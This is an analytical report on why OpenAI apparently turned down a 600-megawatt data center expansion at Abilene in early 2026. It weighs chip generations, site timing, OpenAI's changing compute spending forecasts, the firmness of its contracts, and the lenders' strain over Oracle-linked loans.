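Katti's March 6 post said that OpenAI had put the additional capacity "in other locations". The longer version quoted in *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* (Oladimeji, 2026) named one site under development, the Wisconsin campus that OpenAI is building with Oracle, and said the first steel beams had gone up there that week.

The post doesn't mention financing, power, chips or Crusoe, so it is compatible with all four explanations. If OpenAI moved the capacity elsewhere, rather than counting capacity it had already planned there, the post does contradict the idea that OpenAI simply wanted 600 megawatts less. The post also fits The Information's timing a little better than it fits a sudden collapse of talks, because Katti was already describing a finished choice on the day of the leak.

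When OpenAI announced the possible expansion in September 2025, it said it was still evaluating additional sites. According to Oladimeji, Katti joined OpenAI from Intel that November, the month crews began clearing the expansion site. New executives often review the plans they inherit, which might explain some of the changing forecasts, but no one has reported this.

### How much better are the newer chips?

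The table gives a rough test of the chip explanation by comparing Epoch AI's estimates for the existing campus, with Blackwell chips, to its projections for Microsoft's campus, with Rubin chips. The last three rows are ratios of figures in the first three.

| | Existing campus (Blackwell) | Microsoft's campus (Rubin, projected) |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 824 megawatts | 672 megawatts |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 1,019,000 | 1,481,000 |
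| Capital cost | $31.2 billion | $25.5 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 1,240 | about 2,200 |
| Capital cost per H100-equivalent | about $30,600 | about $17,200 |
| Capital cost per megawatt | about $37.9 million | about $37.9 million |

Microsoft's campus would get about 1.8 times as much computing power from each megawatt, and each unit would cost about 44% less to install. If OpenAI's 600 megawatts were IT power, they would have supported about 740,000 H100-equivalents with Blackwell chips, or about 1.32 million with Rubin. Rubin would have provided about 580,000 more, which is over half the existing campus's computing power, for the same electricity and about the same $23 billion.

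The lower cost per unit of computing power, however, follows entirely from the higher computing power per megawatt, because Epoch AI estimates the same capital cost per megawatt for both campuses. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its figures for IT power, computing power and capital costs all come from models, not from the companies' accounts. The saving would shrink if a megawatt of Rubin equipment cost more than a megawatt of Blackwell, and would disappear at about $67 million per megawatt, 78% above the estimate. Nvidia might also have cut the price of Blackwell by 2027, although a discount would not ease a shortage of electricity at a site.

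Measuring in H100-equivalents also understates the newer chips' advantage, because it counts only a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. It leaves out memory, networking and the gains from arithmetic with fewer bits, all of which affect what it costs to run a finished model. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia advertises a cost per token (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) about ten times lower than Blackwell's, and says that some types of model can be trained with a quarter as many chips. Manufacturers pick comparisons that suit them, so the factor of 1.8 is a safer basis. Even that would be a strong reason not to fill a new site with Blackwell chips in 2027.

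### Why refuse the land as well as the chips?

But Microsoft took the same land, with the same wait for power, and Epoch AI expects it to install Rubin chips there. OpenAI could in principle have done the same. The comparison therefore explains much better why OpenAI would refuse more Blackwell buildings than why it would refuse the site itself.

In September 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent with Nvidia to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Rubin-class systems, Tom's Hardware noted. A company with that plan would not want to spend its money on Blackwell, but it would need a lot of land with power. Newer chips are always on the way, so that alone is not enough reason to reject a site. Nvidia plans an "Ultra" version of Rubin for 2027 and another generation, Feynman, for 2028, so Microsoft's second building, due in November 2028, may also open with chips that Nvidia has begun to replace.

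OpenAI may have turned the expansion down because Oracle was offering only a Blackwell build. The Decoder's report of six more buildings gives this some support. Six buildings of the existing type have 618 megawatts of IT power, close to the 600 megawatts OpenAI had announced, which suggests that Oracle and Crusoe meant to repeat the existing design. Microsoft, by contrast, is getting two much larger buildings for denser equipment.

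Satellite images count against this answer, though. According to Epoch AI, crews were still clearing the land in mid-January 2026. With no foundations or walls in place, Crusoe could still have designed different buildings for OpenAI, as it may later have done for Microsoft. If the offer was tied to Blackwell, the reason was more likely commercial than physical, such as chips that Oracle had already ordered or a price that assumed a copy of the existing buildings. There is no direct evidence of either.

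#### Timing

OpenAI may have preferred sites that would be ready sooner. Epoch AI's April 2026 survey of the Stargate sites lists five other campuses large enough to add 600 megawatts or fit them within existing plans. Only the Ohio site is too small, with at most 300 megawatts.

| Campus | Planned facility power | Main power source | Progress by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 gigawatts | Gas plant on site | Roof going up; first building due for handover in late 2026 |
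| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 gigawatts | New supply, mostly on site | Steel frame and some roofing; first building due by October 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 gigawatts | Gas plants on site | Foundations |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 gigawatts | Grid | Foundations, and steel from March |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 gigawatts | Grid | Foundations |

The first buildings in Shackelford County and Milam County were due at least six months before Crusoe expected to power any part of the expansion site. Even if installing the chips took some months, OpenAI could hope to be running Rubin in those counties by early or mid-2027. This supports the idea that OpenAI did not need Abilene to get its first Rubin chips.

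Moving the extra 600 megawatts to other campuses wouldn't necessarily have given OpenAI the capacity any sooner. OpenAI was already going to use the early buildings at those campuses, so added capacity would normally come later. Epoch AI didn't expect all five campuses to be complete until the last quarter of 2028, a year after Microsoft's second building at Abilene. Construction at the Wisconsin site that Katti mentioned was still at an early stage. OpenAI therefore had good reason not to worry about losing the expansion site, but the timing is only weak evidence that another site was faster.

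#### Cluster design

OpenAI may also have wanted its Rubin chips together in larger groups. Chips training the same model usually work in step and exchange results constantly. If some are slower, the others have to wait for them, or engineers have to divide the work unevenly. Training on one generation of chips in one place is simpler, so adding Rubin chips next to 400,000 Blackwell chips would have been worth less than the total suggests.

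The Rubin buildings could still have formed a separate cluster with more computing power than the whole existing campus. But Epoch AI projects 4.2 million H100-equivalents in Shackelford County and 4.6 million in Doña Ana County, each more than three times what 600 megawatts of Rubin would provide. OpenAI might well prefer to plan its largest training runs at those sites. This explains the decision better than timing does, because Microsoft could value the expansion site as a large new campus while OpenAI saw it as a medium-sized one.

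This explanation applies mainly to training, which requires many chips to work on the same problem. Serving ChatGPT's users doesn't, and OpenAI uses Abilene for both. If OpenAI was short of computing power, it could have used the expansion site to serve users and freed other chips for training.

#### Price

The rent may have been too high for OpenAI or for Oracle. Crusoe had little reason to offer a discount, because few large, cleared sites were available and Meta and Microsoft were soon interested in this one. The site also needed its own power plant or costly grid equipment, and Epoch AI notes that on-site gas plants probably save time but raise costs.

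Yet OpenAI accepted on-site gas power in New Mexico and in Shackelford County, just across the county line from Abilene, so the high price of power alone would be an odd reason to refuse Abilene. The rents that Crusoe asked of Oracle and that Microsoft agreed to pay aren't public, so outsiders can't test the more general claim that OpenAI could get a better price elsewhere.

#### Control

Finally, OpenAI may have wanted more control over its data centers. At Abilene, it depends on Oracle, Crusoe and Lancium for access to its chips, and after an outage in the cooling equipment it might reasonably have wanted to depend on fewer companies.

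Most of the evidence is against this explanation. In March 2026 OpenAI was moving toward leasing more capacity from cloud providers, according to Oladimeji, citing The Information. That should have made another lease through Oracle more attractive. Katti's own example of an alternative is Wisconsin, where Oracle will own the hardware and a developer, Vantage, is building the campus, so OpenAI gains little control by moving there. OpenAI's direct lease of a campus from SB Energy in August fits the explanation better, but it came five months after the Abilene news.

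### What can be true together, and what would settle it

Most of these explanations are compatible, and some may describe the same events from different sides. Suppose that by February OpenAI knew the expansion site would have no power before 2027, had larger campuses coming for its Rubin chips, and decided it could do without the 600 megawatts at Abilene. Someone at Oracle or Crusoe who had spent months negotiating the expansion would see this as another change in OpenAI's forecasts. Oracle would then have had to find a new customer and persuade lenders again, and it could have given up a few weeks later over financing.

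This is the most plausible account, because it fits the sequence of events The Information reported, Katti's statement and Crusoe's later timetable. But almost everything now public also fits a serious alternative, that money was the main reason. Oracle or Crusoe may have asked OpenAI for firmer commitments than it wanted to give, and people close to OpenAI may have offered the chips afterwards as a more flattering reason.

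If power and chips decided the matter, easier financing would not have kept OpenAI at Abilene, whereas if money decided it, OpenAI would have accepted a Rubin campus there on suitable terms. The draft lease, or the emails around it, would show which chips and dates Oracle proposed and what guarantees it wanted. The exact date of OpenAI's refusal would also help, because a refusal that came before the cold weather can't have been a response to the outage.

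Future construction will also provide some evidence. If Oracle expands a campus by 600 megawatts beyond earlier plans and uses the added capacity for Rubin chips, that will support both Katti's statement and the chip explanation. If the planned totals don't change, the move may not have added any capacity elsewhere.

Epoch AI cites an air permit application with blueprints of the buildings on the expansion site, and the timing of those designs could help show why OpenAI declined. If Crusoe had already drawn two large buildings for dense equipment before OpenAI declined, OpenAI was probably not limited to a copy of the Blackwell campus, and the chip explanation is much weaker. If Crusoe drew them only afterwards, OpenAI may never have had the chance to take the campus that Microsoft is getting.

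## Did OpenAI want less computing power?

In early 2026 OpenAI probably planned for less computing power than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the previous autumn, but still many times what it was running. By July its spending forecast had risen again, and in August it leased a campus in Ohio more than ten times the size of the expansion it had turned down at Abilene. The Abilene decision is therefore weak evidence of a retreat, and any retreat was short.

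Much of the commentary in March 2026 did not distinguish between how much computing power OpenAI wanted, how much it had contracted for and how much was running. A company may want more but contract for less because it can't raise the money, or contract for more while its running capacity stays the same because the buildings are late. The three amounts were far apart that month. Altman had spoken of 30 gigawatts, the seven Stargate sites in the United States had plans for a little over 9, and two of the eight buildings at Abilene were running.

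The expansion site had no running computers and, as far as anyone has shown, no signed contract, so OpenAI's decision to turn it down is at most a sign of what the company wanted.

### The case that OpenAI was retreating

In October 2025 Altman said on a livestream that OpenAI was committed to developing 30 gigawatts of computing for $1.4 trillion and would eventually like to add a gigawatt every week, according to *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale* (Seetharaman, 2025). Four months later, OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to an unnamed person cited in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). A source gave Reuters the same figure, in The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). The second total is 57% lower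 than the first.

The timing is consistent with OpenAI cutting back. These reports appeared on February 20, and The Information wrote on March 9 that OpenAI had declined the expansion several weeks earlier. A company that has just promised investors it will spend less will look for projects to drop, and a site without a signed lease costs little to drop.

There was also some reason to expect less demand. OpenAI had aimed for one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and had about 900 million in February, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Estrada (2026) in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*. If the number was still growing, OpenAI missed its target by more than 10%. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets and that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had warned colleagues about possible trouble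 funding future computing contracts. These reports, and the changing demand forecasts that Bloomberg's sources complained of, are consistent with an account in which growth disappointed, OpenAI lowered its plans, and the Abilene expansion was one of the first projects dropped as a result.

Parts of this are weak. Altman and Friar called the Journal's claims "ridiculous", although their denial, as Estrada quotes it, includes no alternative figures. Bloomberg's sources did not say whether the forecasts had gone up or down. The number of users is also a rough guide to how much computing OpenAI needs, because a long task in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, uses far more than a ChatGPT question. OpenAI pointed to "breakout Codex growth" in its response to the Journal's report. The number of chips needed to train a new model also doesn't depend on how many people used the last one.

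### What the $1.4 trillion and the $600 billion cover

The strongest apparent evidence for a retreat, the fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, compares figures that cover different periods. In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout* (2025). That period runs to 2033, while the $600 billion stops at 2030.

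Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion for 2026 to 2030. A company that is still building would spend more in the later years, so the actual total through 2030 should be lower. HSBC analysts estimated OpenAI's costs at $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030, with total commitments reaching $1.4 trillion by 2033 (Fortune, 2025). Compared with the $792 billion estimate, $600 billion is a cut of 24%.

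OpenAI probably did cut its planned spending, though by much less than the headline figures suggest. After spending $600 billion by 2030, it would have to spend another $800 billion in three years to reach $1.4 trillion by 2033. That is about $267 billion a year, nearly all the revenue it forecast for 2030.

The two figures also seem to measure different costs. Altman's $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts comes to about $47 billion per gigawatt, close to the capital cost of more than $40 billion that Seetharaman gave, so it looks like the price of building the data centers and filling them with chips, whoever pays. OpenAI mostly rents its computing power. When Oracle buys the chips for a campus, their full price counts toward a construction total at once, but OpenAI pays it off over years of use. A data center that opened in late 2030 would therefore add its full cost to the $1.4 trillion but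 almost nothing to OpenAI's own spending through 2030. However, Blockchain News, a site for cryptocurrency traders, described the $1.4 trillion as the total cost of ownership, which normally includes electricity and upkeep.

The larger figure was never a sum of binding contracts either. It included the deals with AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and Oracle, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend*, and the Nvidia deal rested on a letter of intent. In early 2026 the $100 billion in that letter became a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The change shows that a large part of an announced total can disappear without anyone breaking a contract, though it reduced Nvidia's planned investment, not OpenAI's purchases.

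A second forecast from February was slightly higher, at $665 billion for training and running models through 2030, according to The Decoder's summary of internal documents seen by The Information. By July OpenAI expected to spend even more, according to a presentation it prepared that month for a computing deal, which the Financial Times reported on in September. The presentation put spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, 43% above February's $600 billion forecast, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

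| Figure | Origin | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Altman, October and November 2025 | About eight years | 30 gigawatts, including deals that were not binding |
| $792 billion | HSBC's model, November 2025 | Late 2025 to 2030 | Cloud and AI infrastructure costs |
| About $600 billion | Unnamed sources, February 2026 | Through 2030 | Spending on computing |
| $665 billion | Internal documents, February 2026, in The Decoder | Through 2030 | Training and running models |
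| $856 billion | OpenAI's presentation of July 2026, in Stan | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure |

Stan warns that "infrastructure" may include costs that the February figure left out. OpenAI also had a reason to look like a big customer in a presentation for a computing deal. But unless different definitions explain the entire $256 billion difference, the forecast rose at least somewhat. If OpenAI scaled back in February, it had probably changed its mind within five months.

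### What else OpenAI was signing at the time

The Information asked on March 9 whether the Abilene news meant that demand for AI computing was cooling, and wrote, "The short answer is no." That answer concerns the whole market, as does its report that Oracle had wanted the site for another customer, so neither is much evidence about OpenAI's own needs.

OpenAI's other deals from those weeks are better evidence of whether it wanted less computing power. On January 9, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had signed a 1.2-gigawatt lease with SB Energy for what is now the Milam County campus. In late February, about a week before Bloomberg's report, it announced new capacity commitments along with a funding round, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*. *OpenAI Closes $110 Billion Round Led by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank*, from the news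 aggregator Particle.news, lists 3 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin systems for running models, 2 gigawatts for training them, and at least 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips.

Those commitments come to 7 gigawatts, nearly twelve times the 600 megawatts at Abilene. OpenAI made them at about the time it was turning the site down, which suggests that it didn't want less computing power. But the letter of intent with Nvidia had been for at least 10 gigawatts, and the 5 gigawatts announced in February may have been a first installment or a smaller replacement. If they were a replacement, OpenAI's plans with its main chip supplier had shrunk by at least half.

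### The seven Stargate sites

Epoch AI surveyed the seven US sites in April 2026 and found active development at all of them, although at Lordstown, Ohio, the land had only been cleared. It expected the sites to reach a total of more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, enough to run the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips, or about as much AI computing power as the world had at the end of 2025. That total excludes the expansion site, which OpenAI had already turned down.

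Abilene was the only Stargate site running, but OpenAI also buys computing from cloud companies, the largest of which is Microsoft, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. OpenAI's executives have said that its capacity grew tenfold from 2023 to 2025, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI’s $1.4 Trillion AI Buildout Faces New $14 Billion Loss Projection*, and most of that growth came before Abilene opened. Nearly all the capacity planned under Stargate, however, was still under construction.

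Cleanview shows the shortage more plainly by comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Amazon began building a campus for Anthropic in Indiana around the time Crusoe started at Abilene. Cleanview estimates from satellite images that the Indiana campus passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, five times what Stargate had running. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that the company had a "real structural advantage" because it had secured computing power sooner. Cleanview points out that this advantage depends on OpenAI's data centers being finished on time.

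#### Would a replacement have come sooner?

If OpenAI did not have enough computing capacity running, it should have cared a lot about how soon it could replace the dropped expansion. In April, extra capacity at the other Stargate campuses did not look likely to arrive sooner than at the expansion site, whose first building is due to open in September 2027. Construction since then has given little reason to think otherwise.

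SB Energy's first building in Milam County was due by October 2026. When the company filed on November 19, it had no data center in operation and expected its first rent late in the year, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a machine-generated summary. Even a month or two late, the building would be ready long before Abilene's expansion. But OpenAI leased the Milam campus in January, before it gave up the Abilene expansion, so Milam can't count as a replacement.

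In March, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have brought gas to the Doña Ana campus, and Cleanview reported in June that opponents might delay the project by years. The Shackelford County campus depends on more than 670 gas engines. Cleanview argues that such plants, which were supposed to save time, have been slow and expensive at Stargate. It cites Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, who put the cost of Crusoe's data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants. An ordinary building with a grid connection and no chips costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. The Wisconsin and Michigan campuses avoid this problem by drawing on the grid, but in April they were still at an early stage.

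So OpenAI does not seem to have given up the expansion for capacity that would be ready sooner. This suggests that it wanted less computing power, because a company desperate for it in late 2027 would probably have taken the Abilene site as well as the others. But it would also fit with OpenAI preferring larger campuses for its Rubin chips and being willing to wait for them.

### The Ohio lease

On August 17, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had secured about 8 gigawatts of IT power in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium plant. Cooling and other uses bring the total to the 10 gigawatts reported in headlines. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028 and the rest by 2032. Epoch AI's survey did not include this campus, which is larger than the seven sites combined.

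By August, OpenAI clearly wanted much more computing power, but it is less clear how firmly its 8-gigawatt lease binds it. OpenAI starts paying for each part only when SB Energy finishes it, and the project depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. Signing therefore costs OpenAI far less at the start than the lease's size suggests.

SB Energy may also fail to deliver. Latitude Media (2026) found in the company's stock market filing that the campus was not yet under construction, and that nobody had financed or contracted for the gas plants meant to supply it. SB Energy has put off its stock market listing, perhaps into 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. The county's agreement wasn't final either. On November 18 Pike County (2026) published terms for public comment that allow for "up to seventeen" buildings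 and set out what happens if SB Energy builds fewer.

The contracts also cover what happens if OpenAI leaves. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI cancels the lease and no other tenant is found (Deutscher, citing the Wall Street Journal). The guarantee applies to the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia can choose to back another 3.8, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*. The same article identifies the tenant as an OpenAI affiliate, so SB Energy might be able to claim only against that affiliate unless OpenAI itself has guaranteed the rent.

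OpenAI had another motive for signing the lease. It holds warrants in SB Energy, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* covers their value. A giant lease makes SB Energy worth more, so OpenAI profits from having signed it. Twenty years of rent on finished buildings would far exceed the warrants' value, so the warrants don't make the lease a sham, but they are a reason not to treat all 8 gigawatts as a measure of need.

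### TensorWave, and what might still shrink

In November OpenAI signed a smaller deal for capacity that should arrive sooner. TensorWave, a cloud company that rents out AMD's AI chips, will supply 457 megawatts for six years from several US sites, according to *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026). TensorWave expects to start bringing the capacity online in the first half of 2027 and finish by early 2028, and no other customer will share it. The companies did not disclose the price or the locations.

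Of OpenAI's later deals, this one comes closest to replacing the expansion, at about three quarters of the size and on a similar schedule. But nothing suggests that OpenAI had secured it by March. It also falls under OpenAI's partnership with AMD, which Altman had already counted in the $1.4 trillion. The deal therefore adds to the computing power OpenAI has contracted for, but perhaps not to the total it wanted. In 2026, many of OpenAI's loose targets from the year before either shrank or became contracts with a named supplier and a date.

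The separate "commitments" that OpenAI announced on November 5 were promises to the towns around its data centers, such as paying for grid upgrades and publishing noise projections (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). They came two days after an election in which voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress after supporting curbs on data center construction. OpenAI may yet end up with less capacity than it has signed for because local governments refuse it, but that would not show whether its demand for computing power had changed.

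### How firm are the contracts?

*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the small newsletter AIStockWire and dated November 14, gives the most complete public count of OpenAI's computing contracts. It lists $730.4 billion of signed contracts. For $688 billion of this, no public document shows whether OpenAI can cancel. OpenAI can cancel part of the remaining $42.4 billion, which is with CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras.

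The total is fairly well supported. Its largest item is a $300 billion contract with Oracle, for roughly five years and 4.5 gigawatts. OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that it had signed the contract, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025). The second largest is OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The cancellation terms for the remaining $138 billion are not known. Most of it is presumably with Amazon, since Particle.news put the February expansion of that partnership alone at $100 billion over eight years.

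OpenAI's own accounts are a better check. They showed about $665 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March, according to The Next Web, which is $65 billion less than AIStockWire's total. The gap is not surprising, because the newsletter counts contracts at their maximum value, covers seven and a half more months and may include sums that OpenAI has already paid. (The Decoder's forecast of spending through 2030 is also $665 billion, apparently by coincidence.) Purchase commitments are normally those a company can't freely cancel, which suggests that most of the money is more than a statement of intent.

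Oracle's filings support the same conclusion. At the end of August, Oracle reported $664 billion of contracted future revenue from all its customers (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up*). Accounting rules let a company count only revenue from enforceable contracts. The total probably includes most of OpenAI's $300 billion, since it is hard to see how Oracle could reach $664 billion without it. If so, Oracle and its auditors regard the OpenAI contract as binding.

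Even a contract labeled non-cancelable can end early. Anthropic has published its terms ahead of a stock market listing, and AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of its contracts as non-cancelable. Anthropic can still leave its large deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. OpenAI probably has similar clauses, as most large customers do, but outsiders can't check because it has not yet made a public filing of its own. Some Stargate buildings are so late that a supplier's failure to deliver might be OpenAI's easiest way to end a contract.

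AIStockWire's total also leaves out OpenAI's largest deal by power. The newsletter lists data center leases in a separate table to avoid counting the same capacity twice. It values all the signed leases there at $201 billion, but SB Energy alone reports a backlog of about $439 billion, nearly all of it rent from data centers and, judging by its list of projects, nearly all from OpenAI. The newsletter must therefore be leaving out or discounting most of the Ohio campus. That is defensible, because SB Energy's filing calls its backlog "a hypothetical estimate", and Cape Fear Advisors note that SB Energy expects only about $1 billion of it within 24 months. So OpenAI has signed for far more than $730 billion, but the part beyond that total is much less firm than the Oracle contract.

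### How large were 600 megawatts?

The dropped expansion was small compared with almost everything OpenAI planned, but large compared with what it was running at Abilene. The table treats the 600 megawatts as IT power and converts it to about 800 megawatts for comparisons with facility power.

| Compared with | Size | The expansion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's target of October 2025 | 30 gigawatts | 2 to 3% |
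| The seven Stargate sites in Epoch AI's survey | 9.3 to 9.6 gigawatts | 8 to 9% |
| The Ohio lease | 8 gigawatts | 7.5% |
| The 4.5-gigawatt agreement with Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts | 13% |
| The TensorWave deal | 457 megawatts | 131% |
| The two buildings running at Abilene in March 2026 | 206 megawatts | About 290% |

At the Oracle contract's price per gigawatt, 600 megawatts would cost $40 billion over five years. That is 5.5% of AIStockWire's total and less than a sixth of the rise in OpenAI's forecast between February and July.

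These proportions make it hard to read the decision as part of a 57% cut, which would remove 17 of Altman's 30 gigawatts, or about 28 Abilene expansions. However, most of the 30 gigawatts never had a site, so OpenAI could have given up several of them by not looking for land, and nobody outside the company would have noticed. The Abilene expansion became news because it had a location, a developer and cleared ground.

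Declining the expansion was still a serious decision, because OpenAI gave up nearly three times the computing capacity, measured in power, that it had running at its flagship campus (see the last row of the table). It didn't need the site to meet its 2030 targets, but it could have used the capacity in 2027 and 2028, before most of the other campuses are complete.

### Why Microsoft's lease doesn't answer the question

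Microsoft took the site within three weeks, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted more computing power or less, because Microsoft would have had the same reasons to rent it either way. Microsoft has its own products and cloud customers to supply, including Anthropic, which has a minimum-spend contract with it.

Competition for sites and chips was strong across the industry. Meta had considered the Abilene site before Microsoft took it. AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion of computing contracts for Anthropic, not far below OpenAI's total, and *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes a further agreement by Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips. With this much competition, some company would lease a cleared site with a power plan even if OpenAI had stopped growing.

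The quick lease counts against a general slump in demand for AI computing, which many investors feared in March. It would be evidence about OpenAI only if Microsoft had rented the buildings to run OpenAI's work. That is possible, since Microsoft sells OpenAI computing through Azure, but neither company has said that this is why Microsoft rented them.

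## Whose finances were under strain?

Oracle's finances were under the most strain, which probably affected the Abilene expansion because banks had already lent heavily against Oracle's leases. OpenAI had just raised $110 billion, and Crusoe found another tenant within weeks. Bloomberg reported that the talks had dragged over financing but did not specify whose. The companies' finances are hard to separate because Crusoe's lenders rely on Oracle's rent, and Oracle relies on OpenAI's payments.

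### How developers finance a leased data center

A developer pays for a data center mostly with loans and partly with equity, which is its own and its partners' money. The tenant's rent repays the loans, so lenders care about the length of the lease and the tenant's credit at least as much as about the developer. Landlords have worked this way for years, according to Fortune (2025), but tenants increasingly structure the deals so that less of the liability appears in their own accounts.

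Gardizy reports in *JPMorgan to Lend More Than $7 Billion For OpenAI Data Center* that JPMorgan agreed to lend more than $7 billion for the existing campus, which completed its funding. If this came on top of the $2.3 billion loan for the first phase, and the $15 billion joint venture covers the whole cost, loans paid for a little over 60% and the owners paid for the rest. The owners lose their money first if the rent stops, so lenders who trust a tenant less will ask the owners to put in more.

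Oracle then has to fill the buildings with computers. *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*, a newsletter article from late April 2026 by the technology critic Ed Zitron, cites Jerome Darling of the investment bank TD Cowen, who estimates that construction costs $14 million per megawatt and the computers cost $30 million. Oracle therefore needs about twice as much money for the computers as the developer needs for the building, and it raises much of this by selling bonds. Both the developer's creditors and Oracle's bondholders depend on Oracle for the same site.

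Oracle's leases run much longer than its contract with OpenAI, so Oracle will still owe these developers at least ten years of rent when OpenAI is free to leave.

If lenders trust Oracle a little less, they may charge more interest on data center loans. JPMorgan led the lenders who provided about $38 billion for the two campuses that Vantage is building, in Shackelford County and Wisconsin, according to Business Insider's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt*. Each extra percentage point of interest on that sum costs about $380 million a year. The two campuses are planned for 3.3 gigawatts, so the loans come to about $11.5 billion per gigawatt. PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026) put the Abilene expansion at 800 megawatts. On the same terms, the expansion would have needed about $9.2 billion in loans, and an extra percentage point of interest would have cost about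 $92 million a year.

Oracle would have paid for this through higher rent. According to Zitron, Oracle estimated in 2024 that the existing campus would cost it $2.14 billion a year in rent and electricity, and scaling that figure to the expansion gives about $1.4 billion. One more percentage point of interest would add about 6%. If Oracle also paid a point more to finance $18 billion of chips, the total increase would be about $270 million a year. At the price in its Oracle contract, OpenAI would have paid about $8 billion a year for 600 megawatts, so the increase would be a little over 3% of Oracle's revenue from the expansion.

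A somewhat higher interest rate would therefore have cut into Oracle's profit but probably wouldn't have ended the talks, though they could have ended if lenders had refused to lend at all.

### The banks

A bank that arranges a loan of this size usually sells parts of it to other banks, insurers and funds, a process called syndication. Banks also limit how much they will lend to projects that depend on any one company. If buyers are slow, the unsold parts stay with the arranging bank and use up its limit. It may then be unable to arrange the next loan, even if it thinks the project is sound.

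Banks were already having trouble selling Oracle-linked loans before the Abilene news. In early February they were looking for buyers for $56 billion of these loans, with borrowing costs approaching those of junk bonds, according to Wallstreetcn's *Banks are eager to find a "buyer" for Oracle's $56 billion debt* (2026). Business Insider reported that sales of the $38 billion of Vantage loans had slowed because investors already had a lot of exposure to Oracle, whose credit rating is weaker than Microsoft's or Google's.

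Lenders also demanded stricter lease and debt terms for Oracle's Michigan campus, and Blue Owl, which co-owns the existing Abilene campus, then pulled out of funding it, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Blockspace's *Funding stalls for Oracle’s Michigan datacenter as Blue Owl bows out*. But the Michigan campus had foundations by April 2026, so someone was willing to fund it. Reluctant lenders can delay a project and make it more expensive without stopping it.

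The Wall Street Journal reported on April 23, a month after Microsoft took the Abilene site, that JPMorgan and other banks had struggled to sell on billions of dollars of loans for Oracle-leased data centers because lenders had reached their limits. According to Benzinga's *Why Oracle's AI Spending Spree Has Wall Street On Edge*, the Journal also reported that some lenders avoided projects with Oracle as tenant, which pushed developers like Crusoe to work with Microsoft instead. Zitron, citing the same Journal report, says Microsoft got the Abilene capacity because of the lenders' discomfort.

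This is the best evidence that financing mattered at Abilene, though the Journal's sources were unnamed and Benzinga's summary is about developers in general and doesn't mention the expansion. Still, the expansion is the obvious case of Crusoe replacing Oracle with Microsoft.

In The Information's version, OpenAI left first and Oracle carried on for some weeks with another AI customer in mind. The Journal's account also helps explain why Oracle did not go ahead with that plan. If the lenders' problem was with Oracle, a different customer would not have solved it. The site itself would not have put lenders off, since the same land became easier to finance once a stronger company wanted to rent it. The account does not explain why OpenAI left, and OpenAI could have had different reasons, such as the wait for power.

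The banks may have reached their lending limits before the Abilene expansion needed financing. Oracle wrote on March 9 that it had finished leasing the 4.5 gigawatts, most of it at campuses larger than the expansion. If Oracle needed the banks' remaining lending capacity for those campuses, it made sense to give up the smallest one.

### Crusoe

There is little sign that Crusoe itself was short of money, though it needed a new lease to borrow against. Nvidia's $150 million deposit would have covered less than 2% of the $9.2 billion estimated above, which was enough to hold the site for a while but not to build on it.

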